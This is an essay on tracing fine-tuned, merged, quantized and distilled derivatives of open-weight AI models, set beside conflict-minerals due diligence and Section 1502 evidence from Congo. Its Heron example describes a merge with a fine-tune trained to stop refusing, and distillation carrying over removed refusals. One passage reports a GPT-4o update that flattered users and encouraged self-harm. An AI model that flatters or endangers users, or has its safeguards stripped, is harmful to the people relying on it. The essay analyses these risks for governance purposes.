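# Due diligence on fine-tuned, merged and redistributed versions of released AI models

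## What due diligence on a released model would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are public. The organisation that trained and released it is the original developer. Other people then train the model further on their own data, merge it with other models or shrink it to fit on a laptop, and many of them publish the result. A model made from another model's weights is a derivative, and the person or company that makes it is a modifier. Much of this sharing happens on hubs, websites that host models for download, and the best known is Hugging Face.

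Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Such harms raise the question of whether the original developer can trace what others make from its model and take some responsibility for it. Other industries usually call this kind of work due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting harms linked to a company's business.

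The best-studied precedent is the tracing of the 3T minerals, the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten, which are used in products such as solder, capacitors and cutting tools. Governments and campaigners asked companies to trace these minerals because armed groups in eastern Congo were taking money from the mines and the roads out of them, so buying ore could help fund a war. In 2011, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued non-binding guidance on how companies should do this. A United States disclosure rule then required many of them to investigate where their minerals came from.

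### One model and five descendants

Suppose a fictional company, Northlake, releases a language model, Heron, with 8 billion weights. Northlake paid for the data, the computers and the months of training, and trained Heron to refuse certain requests.

A software firm that serves clinics wants the released model Heron to write up doctors' notes in Portuguese, so it fine-tunes Heron, which means training it further on new data. The firm uses a low-cost method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains an adapter and leaves Heron's own weights unchanged. For a table of weights W, the adapter has two smaller tables, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two smaller tables hold about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1 per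 cent as many. The firm can publish the adapter as a separate file, which is useless without Heron, or add it to Heron's weights and publish a full-size model.

Either way, nearly all of the resulting model's abilities come from Northlake's training, and its clinical style comes from the firm's. Heron's refusals may or may not carry over. Casper and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe when its developer released it. The firm could therefore weaken Heron's safeguards without meaning to or noticing.

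A hobbyist quantizes the full-size clinical model, which means storing each weight at lower precision. At 16 bits per weight, the file takes up about 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits, each weight within a small block can take only sixteen possible values, and the file takes up between 4 and 5 gigabytes. The hobbyist adds no data and does no training, so the copy inherits everything from the original, with small rounding errors throughout. However, a byte-by-byte comparison of the two files would find no resemblance.

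**A merge.** Someone else likes the clinical model but finds it too cautious. A stranger has already published another fine-tune of Heron, trained to stop refusing, and this third person averages the weights of the two. Because both parents started from Heron, the sum comes apart neatly:

merge = Heron + ½ (clinical changes) + ½ (no-refusal changes)

The merged model contains all of Heron and half of what each fine-tune changed. The averaging takes minutes on an ordinary computer and needs no training data. Only testing would show how much clinical skill and how many refusals survive. The file now combines the work of four parties, of whom the person who made it did the least.

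An anonymous account downloads the merge, renames it Kestrel, deletes the description that listed its parents and uploads it again without changing any weights.

**A distilled student.** Finally, a start-up has Kestrel answer several hundred thousand questions and trains a smaller model, Wren, to imitate the answers. This is distillation, and it passes on behaviour without passing on weights. Wren can have a different architecture from Heron. It may have started as another company's open-weight model, in which case its weights come from that model and its behaviour from Kestrel. The start-up paid for the training, and everyone upstream contributed without knowing it. Strictly, Wren is not a derivative of Heron, since nobody made it from Heron's weights. But if Kestrel answers questions that Heron refused, Wren may have learned to answer them too.

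*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes modifiers as ranging from individuals to large corporations. It also says that the original developer is unlikely to predict every modification, and that the modifier may not know enough about the underlying model to judge what a change has done to it.

### The six steps

The standard account of corporate due diligence comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In February 2026 it released a version for AI, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Companies follow the guidance voluntarily, but the OECD says that all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the European Union back it. Its glossary describes due diligence as the work a company does to find harm, prevent or reduce it, and answer for how it responded. The OECD adds there that most other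 risk frameworks cover only a company's own operations and products, while this one also covers harm linked to the company through its business relationships.

The OECD (2026) lists six steps. Applied to Northlake they would look roughly like this:

1. **Embed responsible conduct in policies and management systems.** Northlake makes a senior manager answerable for the work and writes down which risks it will tolerate.
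2. **Identify and assess actual and potential harms.** It keeps an up-to-date registry of AI systems linked to the company and considers how people could foreseeably misuse Heron. It then ranks the risks by likelihood and by severity, which covers how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it.
3. **Cease, prevent and mitigate.** Where Northlake's own conduct does the harm, it stops. Where someone else's does, it uses its leverage, meaning its practical ability to change what the other party does. Disengagement, or ending the relationship, is a last resort.
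4. **Track implementation and results.** It checks whether the measures worked and whether it missed anything the first time.
5. **Communicate.** It publishes the risks it found and what it did about them, including incidents in which someone got round the safeguards.
6. **Provide for remedy, or co-operate in it.** That can mean compensation, an apology or shutting a system down. The step applies when a company has caused or contributed to a harm, which the guidance separates from a mere link to it.

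Although the steps are numbered, companies should carry them out at the same time and keep repeating them. The guidance does not require a company to examine everyone. A general-purpose system may connect its developer to thousands of businesses, in which case the OECD tells the developer to find the areas where harm is most likely and most severe and start with those.

On paper, the OECD guidance covers open-weight models. It includes enterprises that build or adapt a model, and those that make a system available through any channel, including open-source distribution. Northlake, the clinical software firm and the start-up are all covered, with lighter expectations for the smaller ones. The hobbyist and the anonymous account probably aren't, because the guidance is addressed to enterprises.

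Step 3 is harder to apply to a released model. The OECD suggests influencing a customer after a sale by restricting services that the system needs to run, such as customer support, updates and servers. A copy of Heron on a stranger's own machine needs none of these. The OECD also proposes licences whose terms the owner can enforce, but acknowledges that this is "potentially difficult for fully downloadable or open systems".

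### Tracing back and tracing forward

"Tracing" covers two different jobs here, and talk of model lineage (the record of which model came from which) tends to run them together.

A buyer of minerals wants to know, before paying, what has already happened at the mine. In its introduction to the minerals guidance, the OECD distinguishes two ways of finding out. Chain of custody is the document trail of everyone who held the ore, including production records, bills of lading and export certificates. Traceability is the physical tracking of the ore from the mine to the smelter. Models have rough equivalents of both. A hub page that names a model's parent is a custody document, and a fingerprint, which is a pattern in the weights that identifies the parent, is closer to physical tracking.

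A hospital considering Kestrel is in the same position as the ore buyer. It wants to know which model Kestrel came from, who changed it, and whether anyone trained out its refusals. The anonymous account has made this hard to discover. But Kestrel has a definite origin, which has been fixed since the merge was finished. It was made by merging two fine-tunes of Heron.

Northlake already knows where Heron came from, so its due diligence is about what strangers have made from it. The number of derivatives can keep growing for as long as anyone has a copy, and those kept on private disks don't appear on any hub. The minerals guidance contains no equivalent requirement, which would mean a mine had to trace its tin into every finished product and ask the owners what they were doing with it.

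One piece of evidence can serve both jobs. If Kestrel's page had still named its parents, the hospital could have looked up the model's ancestry and Northlake could have found the descendant. But the hospital has only one file to check, while Northlake would have to examine every file that might be derived from Heron, including those whose makers tried to hide the connection. The clinical software firm has both jobs, since it builds on Heron and other people build on its work.

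### Ore and files

Several other differences bear on how far the minerals precedent can carry over.

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so inspectors can't track copies the way they track minerals. A tonne of ore can only be in one place at a time, which lets inspectors compare quantities. The OECD lists as a warning sign a country declaring more of a mineral than its known reserves or expected production could supply, because the surplus must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from across the border. Making a thousand copies of Kestrel uses up none of Heron, so comparing inputs with outputs can't reveal a hidden copy.

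Ore also has to pass through a smelter before anyone can use the metal, and there are few smelters. The minerals guidance therefore treats smelters as control points and calls for independent audits of them. For AI, the OECD suggests that makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and very large online platforms may play a similar role. A big model hub resembles a smelter in some ways, since it sits between many modifiers and many users. But a model file doesn't have to pass through a hub, because one person can send it directly to another.

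A company that pays for ore can also ask the seller questions, write conditions into the contract or take its next order elsewhere. Northlake and the hobbyist have very likely never exchanged a message or a payment. Heron may come with a licence, but a licence that a stranger accepts by clicking creates only a thin relationship, and Northlake has no order to withhold, only the next version of Heron. It isn't clear that an anonymous download creates a "business relationship" in the OECD's sense. In the guidance's examples of how companies become involved in harm, the parties subscribe to a service, buy something or receive access from a supplier.

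The last difference is recall. A buyer who learns something bad about a mine can't undo past purchases but can stop buying, and the mine loses business. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it had kept on its servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, every existing copy would still work.

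Origins may be easier to trace in a merged model than in smelted metal. A smelter melts ore from many mines together, and the resulting metal gives little indication of where it came from, which is why much of the due diligence on minerals focuses on the steps before smelting. A merge combines its parents' weights by arithmetic, and the formula for Kestrel includes all of Heron's weights. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can reliably recover them from the finished file. Wren contains none of Heron's weights, so an investigator would have only its behaviour to go on.

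## The conflict minerals disclosure rule and what companies could find out

The OECD's minerals guidance is voluntary, but US law made part of this due diligence mandatory. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that Congress passed in July 2010, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to make companies report where their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold came from. The law calls these four "conflict minerals". The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, and companies filed the first reports in 2014.

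A 2008 Senate bill would have banned imports of certain products if they contained coltan or tin ore from Congolese mines run by groups that committed serious abuses. Section 1502 relies on disclosure instead. In its final rule, *Conflict Minerals* (2012), the SEC interprets Congress's main purpose as making it harder for armed groups to fund themselves from the trade.

A company that investigates properly and reports what it finds has complied with the rule, even if it bought ore from a mine that an armed group controls. Sanctions and other laws may still apply to the purchase. The SEC can act against a company for failing to report as the rule requires.

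### Who has to file, and what

The rule applies to companies that file reports with the SEC and make products, or hire others to make them, in which at least one of the four metals is necessary. Private companies are exempt. Many still do much of the same work because their customers ask for the information, according to *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026), a guide for filers by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

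The SEC staff's *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2013) explains how the rule applies in some unusual cases. A company doesn't come under the rule by etching its logo onto someone else's generic product. If it puts someone else's generic component into its own product, the rule applies and it has to ask where the metal in that component came from. The rule doesn't cover packaging. It also doesn't cover a cruise line's ship, because the line sells a service.

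A company under the rule has to carry out a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out in good faith whether its metals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or one of nine adjoining countries, and whether they came from scrap. The SEC doesn't prescribe a method, but it accepts reasonably reliable statements about which facilities processed the metal and where the ore came from. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, says on its advice page *Do I need information from all my suppliers* that a company needn't hear from every supplier, provided it doesn't ignore warning signs about those it hasn't heard from.

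If the inquiry gives no reason to think that the metals came from those ten countries, or suggests that they came from scrap, the company only has to describe the inquiry and its result on a short document called Form SD. If the company has reason to believe that the metals may have come from the region and may not be scrap, it must carry out due diligence on their source and chain of custody, following a recognised framework, which in practice is the OECD's.

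The company describes this work in a Conflict Minerals Report, attaches it to Form SD and puts both on its website. The report typically covers the products, the smelters the company knows of, the countries that supplied those smelters and what the company did to find this out.

The law also called for an independent audit of the report. The auditor only had to say whether the design of the due diligence matched the framework and whether the company had done what it described. SEC staff confirmed that the auditor did not have to judge whether the due diligence was complete or reasonable.

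### From a questionnaire to a list of smelters

Suppose a listed company designs and sells home routers, and pays a factory in Malaysia to assemble them. The routers have tin in the solder, tantalum in the capacitors and gold on the connectors. The company buys none of these metals directly and has never dealt with a smelter.

A company begins by sending its suppliers a standard form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, on which they report whether their parts contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold and which smelters processed the metal. A capacitor maker, for example, can't answer until it has asked the firm that sells it tantalum powder, and that firm may have to ask its own supplier, and so on until the questions reach a business that buys from a smelter.

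Suppliers' responses are often poor. The fullest account is *Conflict Minerals* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. People in the industry told GAO that some distributors refuse to fill in the form because they don't manufacture anything. Other suppliers send one answer covering everything they make, including parts the customer never bought. The router company's list may therefore include smelters that have nothing to do with its routers.

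The company merges the answers into a single list of smelters and compares it with an industry list of those that have passed an audit. JD Supra's *Second Conflict Minerals Report Filed* describes one early filing, in which the company approached 128 suppliers and received 74 replies naming 209 smelters and refiners. The industry scheme recognised 193 of those names, and 68 were on its certified list. So more than two-fifths of the suppliers hadn't replied, and about two-thirds of the named facilities weren't certified.

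Even with a complete list of certified smelters, the router company might not know which country its metal came from. Smelters regard their sources as commercially sensitive. According to GAO, some audit programmes therefore disclose only whether a smelter buys from high-risk or low-risk places, while others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit.

The router company then files its Form SD for the previous calendar year, normally by 31 May. A real form can be very short. One example is the form that an executive at Corning, the American glass manufacturer, signed on 26 May, with the company's *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026) attached.

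When companies publish their supplier lists, outsiders can check them. In November 2025 the campaign group International Rights Advocates alleged in a lawsuit that three Chinese smelters had processed coltan smuggled through Rwanda after armed groups seized mines in Congo. AppleInsider's *Apple's latest conflict mineral report contradicts previous complaints over their use* notes that all three were on Apple's 2024 list of supply chain partners.

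The hospital considering Kestrel has one advantage over the router company. It holds the whole model file and can test it without asking anyone.

### What a sample of 100 filings showed

The law required GAO to report to Congress on the rule at regular intervals, ending with its October 2024 report. GAO's series therefore ends with the 2023 filings, which cover minerals used in 2022. In 2023, 1,017 companies filed. GAO randomly sampled 100 of these filings; one analyst recorded the contents of each and a second checked the record. The resulting estimates apply to all filers, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way.

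The percentages below are GAO's estimates of the share of all filers that gave each answer after the country-of-origin inquiry, before any due diligence.

| Year of filing | Companies filing | Reached a preliminary finding | Found that metals may have come from the region | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% | 4% | 67% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 29% | 42% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% | 25% | 41% |
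| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% | 32% | 34% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% | 38% | 27% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 50% | 35% | 36% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 42% | 29% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 66% | 41% | 31% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 47% | 33% |

The "preliminary finding" column includes the companies in the "may have come from the region" column and those that concluded their metals came from elsewhere or from scrap. The few remaining companies gave no clear answer.

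GAO sets 2014 aside because it was the first year and the answers were so different. It considers the rise from 49 per cent in 2015 to 63 per cent in 2023 statistically significant. Changes from one year to the next are less reliable, because two samples of this size could differ by chance as much as the 2022 and 2023 figures do.

A preliminary finding is also less conclusive than the term suggests. Of the 63 companies in the 2023 sample that reached one, 47 had found only that their metals might have come from Congo or its neighbours, which is a reason to investigate further.

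An estimated 94 per cent of filers carried out due diligence. Of those companies, 62 per cent reported that they still couldn't determine whether their minerals came from the region, 33 per cent said that the minerals may have come from there, and 5 per cent gave no clear answer. After due diligence, no company in the sample could say that its minerals came from elsewhere or from scrap.

In GAO's summary, the 63 per cent is a share of all filers, and the 62 per cent that follows it is a share of the companies that did due diligence, not of the 63 per cent. That 62 per cent works out at about 58 of the 100 companies in the sample. Because 63 and 58 add up to 121, at least 21 companies must have reported a preliminary finding and then ended their due diligence unable to determine origin.

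Only 15 per cent of the companies that did due diligence said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of that 15 per cent said the minerals had not. So after ten years of filings, no company in the sample reported the kind of purchase that Congress wanted to discourage.

In their filings, about two-thirds of companies mentioned difficulties caused by complicated supply chains or a lack of information about individual products, and 43 per cent mentioned incomplete or inaccurate answers. Among those that surveyed their suppliers, 42 per cent said some hadn't replied. Company representatives told GAO that the largest buyers can use their purchasing power to make suppliers cooperate.

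### Violence and tracking

GAO also tested whether the rule had reduced violence. It used monthly records of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in 90 territories and cities of eastern Congo, from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared how violence changed after July 2010 in the places the law was likely to affect most with how it changed elsewhere. It controlled for lasting differences between places, events that affected the whole region, rainfall, mineral prices and violence nearby.

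GAO found no evidence that the rule had made violence less frequent or less likely. It found that violence had spread in the most affected territories with small-scale gold mines. In the average territory of this kind, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month was 43 to 95 per cent higher than the average before the law. Violence did not spread in a similar way around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace, so armed groups may have moved towards it. A separate analysis of eight neighbouring countries found that the rule had probably not affected violence there.

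The SEC objected that GAO was blaming the rule for effects of the Act itself, and that the statistics couldn't support claims about causes. GAO changed its model, added more checks and got much the same results. I think the SEC is partly right, because GAO counts from July 2010, almost four years before any company filed a report. In September 2010, Congo's president banned mining in the three provinces that contain most of GAO's "affected" territories. The estimates therefore combine the effects of the rule, the ban and whatever buyers did in anticipation. They are decent evidence that these together failed to bring peace, but weaker evidence about the effect of the companies' reports.

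Experts told GAO they didn't expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence much, partly because armed groups have other sources of money. UN investigators reported in 2022 that one armed group, M23, was making about $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through a single border crossing.

GAO's finding that companies got better at tracking their minerals rests on weaker evidence, mainly interviews. The people it interviewed, including 13 from industry, said that the rule had pushed companies to learn about their supply chains and demand more from suppliers. GAO warns that these interviews don't represent the whole industry, but the filings also suggest improvement. More companies reached a preliminary finding than in 2015, and in 2023, 42 companies also reported on cobalt, which the rule doesn't cover. One organisation that helps to trace minerals in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi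 logged 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 as highly serious.

Both findings can be true, because a company can learn a lot about its smelters without any militia losing income. Similarly, a register of AI model derivatives might become more complete every year while the harmful ones kept circulating.

### The court case and the attempts at repeal

The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, challenged the SEC's rule in court. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule, but held that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by requiring companies to state, in their reports and on their websites, that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court reaffirmed its decision in August 2015.

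In response, SEC staff told companies in 2014 that they didn't have to label their products, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". Audits almost disappeared after that, and in 2023 only seven of the 1,017 filers submitted one. Another 114 said they hadn't because of the SEC's guidance. In a report on the 2015 filings, GAO had already warned that Congress lacked information on how accurate the audits and the companies' other checks were.

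A lower court entered the final judgment on 3 April 2017 and sent the rule back to the SEC. Four days later the SEC's staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that filed only the basic disclosures on Form SD, even if those companies' own inquiries had triggered the duty to do due diligence. *Corp Fin Posts Update on Conflict Minerals Disclosure Compliance/Enforcement* (Morrison, 2017) calls this a "partial non-enforcement policy". A company with good reason to suspect that it was using Congolese ore could now file without investigating further, with little fear of punishment.

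The statement doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the whole rule. But they haven't replaced the statement, and Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* describes no notable regulatory change since.

Most companies kept attaching the full report anyway. Ropes & Gray attributed this to habit and uncertainty about how to apply the statement, and one person in the industry told GAO that companies feared losing business. But the number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Some people in the industry think companies stopped expecting enforcement, while SEC officials point to mergers and companies leaving the stock market. The 2017 statement can't explain the whole decline, because the number of filers had already fallen by 91 by 2016.

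In January 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced H.R. 7085, a bill to repeal the disclosure requirements. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 a week later. The official text dated 19 March, the U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), gives the bill's status as "Reported in House", meaning that the committee had sent it to the full House. In June two legislative trackers, wtfvote.us' *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (2026) and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), still listed it on the Union Calendar, a list of bills waiting for the House to consider them. There is no sign of a House vote after that. CDX's *U.S. Congress* (2026), a notice from a compliance data service also dated 19 March, says the bill passed the House and went to the Senate, but this appears to be a mistake.

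The president can also act without a new law. In a letter dated 2 June 2026 (House Financial Services Committee, 2026), Huizenga and the committee's chairman, French Hill, asked President Trump to consider ending the requirements, or at least to revise or waive them. They argued that the rule had cost companies $709 million and six million staff hours. Those figures come from a 2015 newspaper article, so they can't cover later years. They also argued that the rule had driven American firms out of central Africa, helping China and hurting Congolese miners. They quoted GAO's finding on violence but left out its finding on tracking. NAM, the manufacturers' association, says it has made a similar request.

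Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* sets out the very different conditions for the two presidential powers. To end the requirements, the president must certify that no armed groups are still directly involved in the minerals trade and benefiting from it. The evidence GAO cites would make that certification hard to support. Researchers from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups at 29 per cent of them. The United States has since helped to broker a peace agreement between Congo and Rwanda, but the agreement would have to have changed a great deal at the mines to justify certification. To revise the requirements or waive them for up to two years, the president only has to determine that doing so is in the interest of national security.

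## Harm to mining communities when buyers withdrew

Section 1502 allows companies to buy minerals from eastern Congo if they investigate and report. Many buyers left the region anyway, and miners lost their customers.

Companies could keep buying from Congo and document their whole supply chain, or they could buy elsewhere, according to *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018). Documentation was slow and expensive and might not work, and campaigners could still link the company's name to a militia. Buying elsewhere avoided the problem and was usually easy, since Congo supplied 15 to 20 per cent of the world's tantalum but only 6 to 8 per cent of its tin, 2 to 4 per cent of its tungsten and less than 1 per cent of its gold. These estimates are from the Enough Project, a campaign group, and are cited in an early draft of *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*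 (Parker and Vadheim, 2014). Even a mine with no soldiers nearby could lose its buyers, because proving there were none cost a buyer more than switching.

The electronics industry made its withdrawal formal on 1 April 2011, when the Electronic Industry Citizenship Coalition, whose members included Apple, HP, Dell and Microsoft, stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their ore wasn't funding the conflict. Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying there.

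The SEC didn't adopt its rule until August 2012, so these companies were preparing for it before anyone knew what it would require. *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) quotes the political scientist Laura Seay, who blamed the withdrawal on this uncertainty. By 2023 more than half of all filers were reporting that they couldn't tell where their metals came from, an answer the rule permits. If buyers had known in 2011 that they could give this answer, they might have had less reason to leave.

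In 2007 between 710,000 and 860,000 people worked as artisanal miners in Congo's five eastern provinces, digging by hand with their own tools. Some Chinese companies, which the American law didn't cover, kept buying from them, but at prices up to 80 per cent below the world price. Official exports of tin from the area dropped while the world price was still rising. Smuggling makes export figures unreliable, but satellite images are consistent with the drop. Parker and colleagues report that forest clearing slowed around tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T) mines in the zone the policy targeted, but not around gold mines or 3T mines elsewhere.

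Gold largely escaped the boycott. Smugglers handled about 98 per cent of it before and after the law, and most of it went to jewellery markets in the Middle East and East Asia.

### The Congolese government's own ban

In September 2010, about seven weeks after the Dodd-Frank Act became law, President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining in North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. A week later, the mines minister said the ban covered only the 3T minerals, but observers described a lot of confusion about gold. When the ban ended on 10 March 2011, traders had three weeks before the electronics companies' deadline, and they hurried their stockpiles of tin out of North Kivu.

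Kabila said that he wanted to drive "mafia groups" out of mining. Sara Geenen, a researcher quoted by Stoop and colleagues, argued that the government had other aims, such as getting unregistered miners off land that it had granted to industrial companies. Seay thought that the ban wouldn't have happened without the American law, Section 1502. Researchers have blamed the law for some of the harm from the ban, but that harm is an indirect effect of the law only if she was right.

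Most of the studies, like GAO's, can't separate the effects of the law from those of the ban and the boycott. Of the 27 territories that Stoop and colleagues count as affected, for example, 22 were under the ban and the other five came from a US State Department map of conflict mines. Effects that continue for years after March 2011 are harder to attribute to a six-month ban, although the ban could have started them.

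### Infant deaths near the mines

Parker and colleagues investigated whether the loss of trade had caused deaths. They used a national health survey from 2013–14, in which women listed all their children and the dates of any deaths. Their data cover 7,697 births between 2007 and 2012 in 201 eastern villages.

Twenty-three of those villages were inside the targeted zone and within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine. The researchers compared them with villages near 3T mines outside the zone and with villages inside the zone but further from a 3T mine. Together, the two comparisons remove the effects of anything that changed for all the mining villages, such as world prices, or for the whole zone.

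Before the law, 60 of every 1,000 infants in the 23 villages died before their first birthday. Parker and colleagues estimate that the policy added 86 deaths per 1,000, a rise of 143 per cent, and they call this estimate conservative.

The figure of 86 is the difference between the infant death rate in these villages and the rate the researchers think they would have had without the policy. The survey didn't find 146 deaths per 1,000 there. The researchers' estimate for the villages without the policy is very optimistic. As tin prices rose, infant deaths near 3T mines outside the zone fell by about 60 per 1,000 relative to villages without such mines, and the calculation assumes the same fall in the 23 villages. But the villages outside the zone had started with a higher death rate, while the 23 had started at 60 per 1,000. Leaving aside region-wide trends, the same fall would have brought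 infant deaths in the 23 villages down to about zero.

When the comparison was limited to other villages in the zone, the increase was 26 deaths per 1,000, or 43 per cent, which is still very large but more believable.

Several checks support the direction of the result. Infant deaths didn't rise near gold mines, where trade continued. The effect was larger in villages with more 3T mines nearby and weakened with distance from the mines. It also remained when the researchers left out births in 2010. But 23 villages is a small group, and neighbouring villages tend to suffer the same misfortunes. When the researchers allowed for this, the effect was statistically significant in only four of six versions of the analysis.

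Poverty is a likelier cause of the deaths than violence. Controlling for nearby fighting hardly changed the mortality estimate. In 2013 the share of mothers in the affected villages who slept under a bed net, which protects against malaria, was about 18 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison villages. Fewer of these mothers than expected had received care during pregnancy. Parker and colleagues had no good measure of what miners earned, so they can't tell whether families had less money or whether traders and clinics had left too. Families may also have moved away, which would distort the bed-net figures more than the mortality estimates.

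Infant deaths also rose near 3T mines where no armed group had been present before the law, so the boycott hurt people it was not meant to target.

Parker and colleagues tested whether the law could eventually save more children by reducing violence than the boycott harmed, using their estimate of how much each violent event near a village adds to an infant's risk of dying. To offset 86 deaths per 1,000, the law would have had to prevent 116 violent events near each infant's village during the child's first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants lived near that much violence. With the lower estimate of 26 deaths, the law would have had to prevent about 35 events per infant, but the average infant lived near five.

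### Why violence might rise

The campaigners expected armed groups to weaken as their income fell. Parker and Vadheim predicted the opposite, using the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit", an armed group that settles in one place and lives by taxing the people there. Such a group has a reason to keep rival groups out, and not to rob the miners so badly that they stop working. At one Congolese mine, surveyors recorded 12 soldiers who charged everyone an entry fee of 500 to 1,000 francs.

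If a mine's ore stops selling, an armed group can leave the mine and loot villages instead, or fight another group for a gold mine, whose output still sells. Looting should therefore increase near tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T) mines, and battles should increase near gold mines. The 2014 draft, which used data from 2008 to 2011, found more violence against civilians and a shift of battles towards gold territories.

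In the published article, Parker and Vadheim (2017) extended the data to 2004–2012 and compared territories inside the zone with others in eastern Congo. According to Stoop and colleagues, Parker and Vadheim found that the legislation had raised the probability of looting by at least 143 per cent. (The same percentage in the infant mortality study is a coincidence.) Battles also became more likely in territories with gold.

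Their map covered only 659 mines, and surveyors had probably reached the most accessible ones first. Buyers and officials could also reach those mines more easily, so the sample may have exaggerated the law's effects. Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines, then added three more years of data, up to 2015. They compared the 27 affected territories with 43 others, month by month.

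With the larger map but the original end date of 2012, looting in the average affected territory was 89 per cent more likely than before the law, battles were 42 per cent more likely, and riots were three times as likely. By 2015 most of this general rise had faded, but the rise in places with gold had not. In a territory with the average number of gold mines, looting increased by 51 per cent, battles by 44 per cent and attacks on civilians by 28 per cent. Battles there went from occurring in about 13 per cent of months to about 18 per cent. In the quarter of territories with the most gold mines, looting and battles more than doubled.

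Stoop and colleagues also found slightly less looting where there were more 3T mines, but the result was only marginally significant. Miners had been moving to the gold areas as well, so the risk to each person who stayed may not have fallen.

In *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023), Jeffrey Bloem looked beyond eastern Congo to Africa's Great Lakes region and found that conflict had increased after 2010. The evidence for harm outside Congo is weaker, because GAO found that the rule had probably not affected neighbouring countries.

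### The argument over when to start counting

The newest study, *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026), covers events up to the end of 2022. It found that in affected territories with an average number of gold mines, the chance of any violence in a given month rose by 69 per cent and the chance of a battle by 102 per cent. It reports no measurable effect in 3T territories.

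This paper shouldn't count as independent confirmation of GAO's findings, because it appears to be the academic version of the same analysis. US government employees wrote it, it covers the same dates and places, and its figure of 69 per cent is the midpoint of GAO's range.

Rockmore and colleagues did test one serious objection, that better reporting could look like more violence. A monitoring project called the Kivu Security Tracker began work in 2017. Within a year, it supplied 38 per cent of the violent events in the main database for eastern Congo, up from 6 per cent. When the researchers removed those events, the gold result stayed about the same.

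The finding on 3T territories is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. In the main count of violent events, each additional 3T mine is associated with slightly fewer events. In the analysis that groups territories by number of 3T mines, the text describes more violence in some groups where the table shows less.

The main contrary evidence comes from Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024). In *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, they found that after reporting began in 2014, conflicts in the mining areas of countries that the rule covers fell by about 35 per cent relative to other regions. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and compared conflicts from 2010 to 2019 in squares with and without large industrial mines, in covered and uncovered countries, before and after reporting began.

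Baik and colleagues then looked at artisanal mines in eastern Congo. Conflict fell after 2014 in territories with many 3T mines, and there was weak evidence that it rose in territories with many gold mines. Companies also named a growing share of certified smelters in their filings, and they were more likely to move towards certified smelters when more people downloaded those filings. This is a plausible explanation for the fall in conflict, because certified smelters are supposed to refuse ore that funds armed groups.

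Rockmore and colleagues object that data beginning in 2010 include almost no period before the law, so Baik and colleagues are comparing the years of reporting with the years of the ban and the boycott. If the boycott had made violence worse, a fall after 2014 could be a partial recovery. Baik and colleagues chose 2014 to measure what disclosure added, which is reasonable for that purpose, but the comparison can't show whether Congo was better off than it would have been without the law.

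The two results may well be compatible. Violence could have risen when buyers left and then eased around 3T mines as certification spread and some buyers returned. Averaged over 2010 to 2022, the rise and the fall could roughly cancel out in the 3T territories. Certification could do less in the gold territories because gold is so easy to smuggle.

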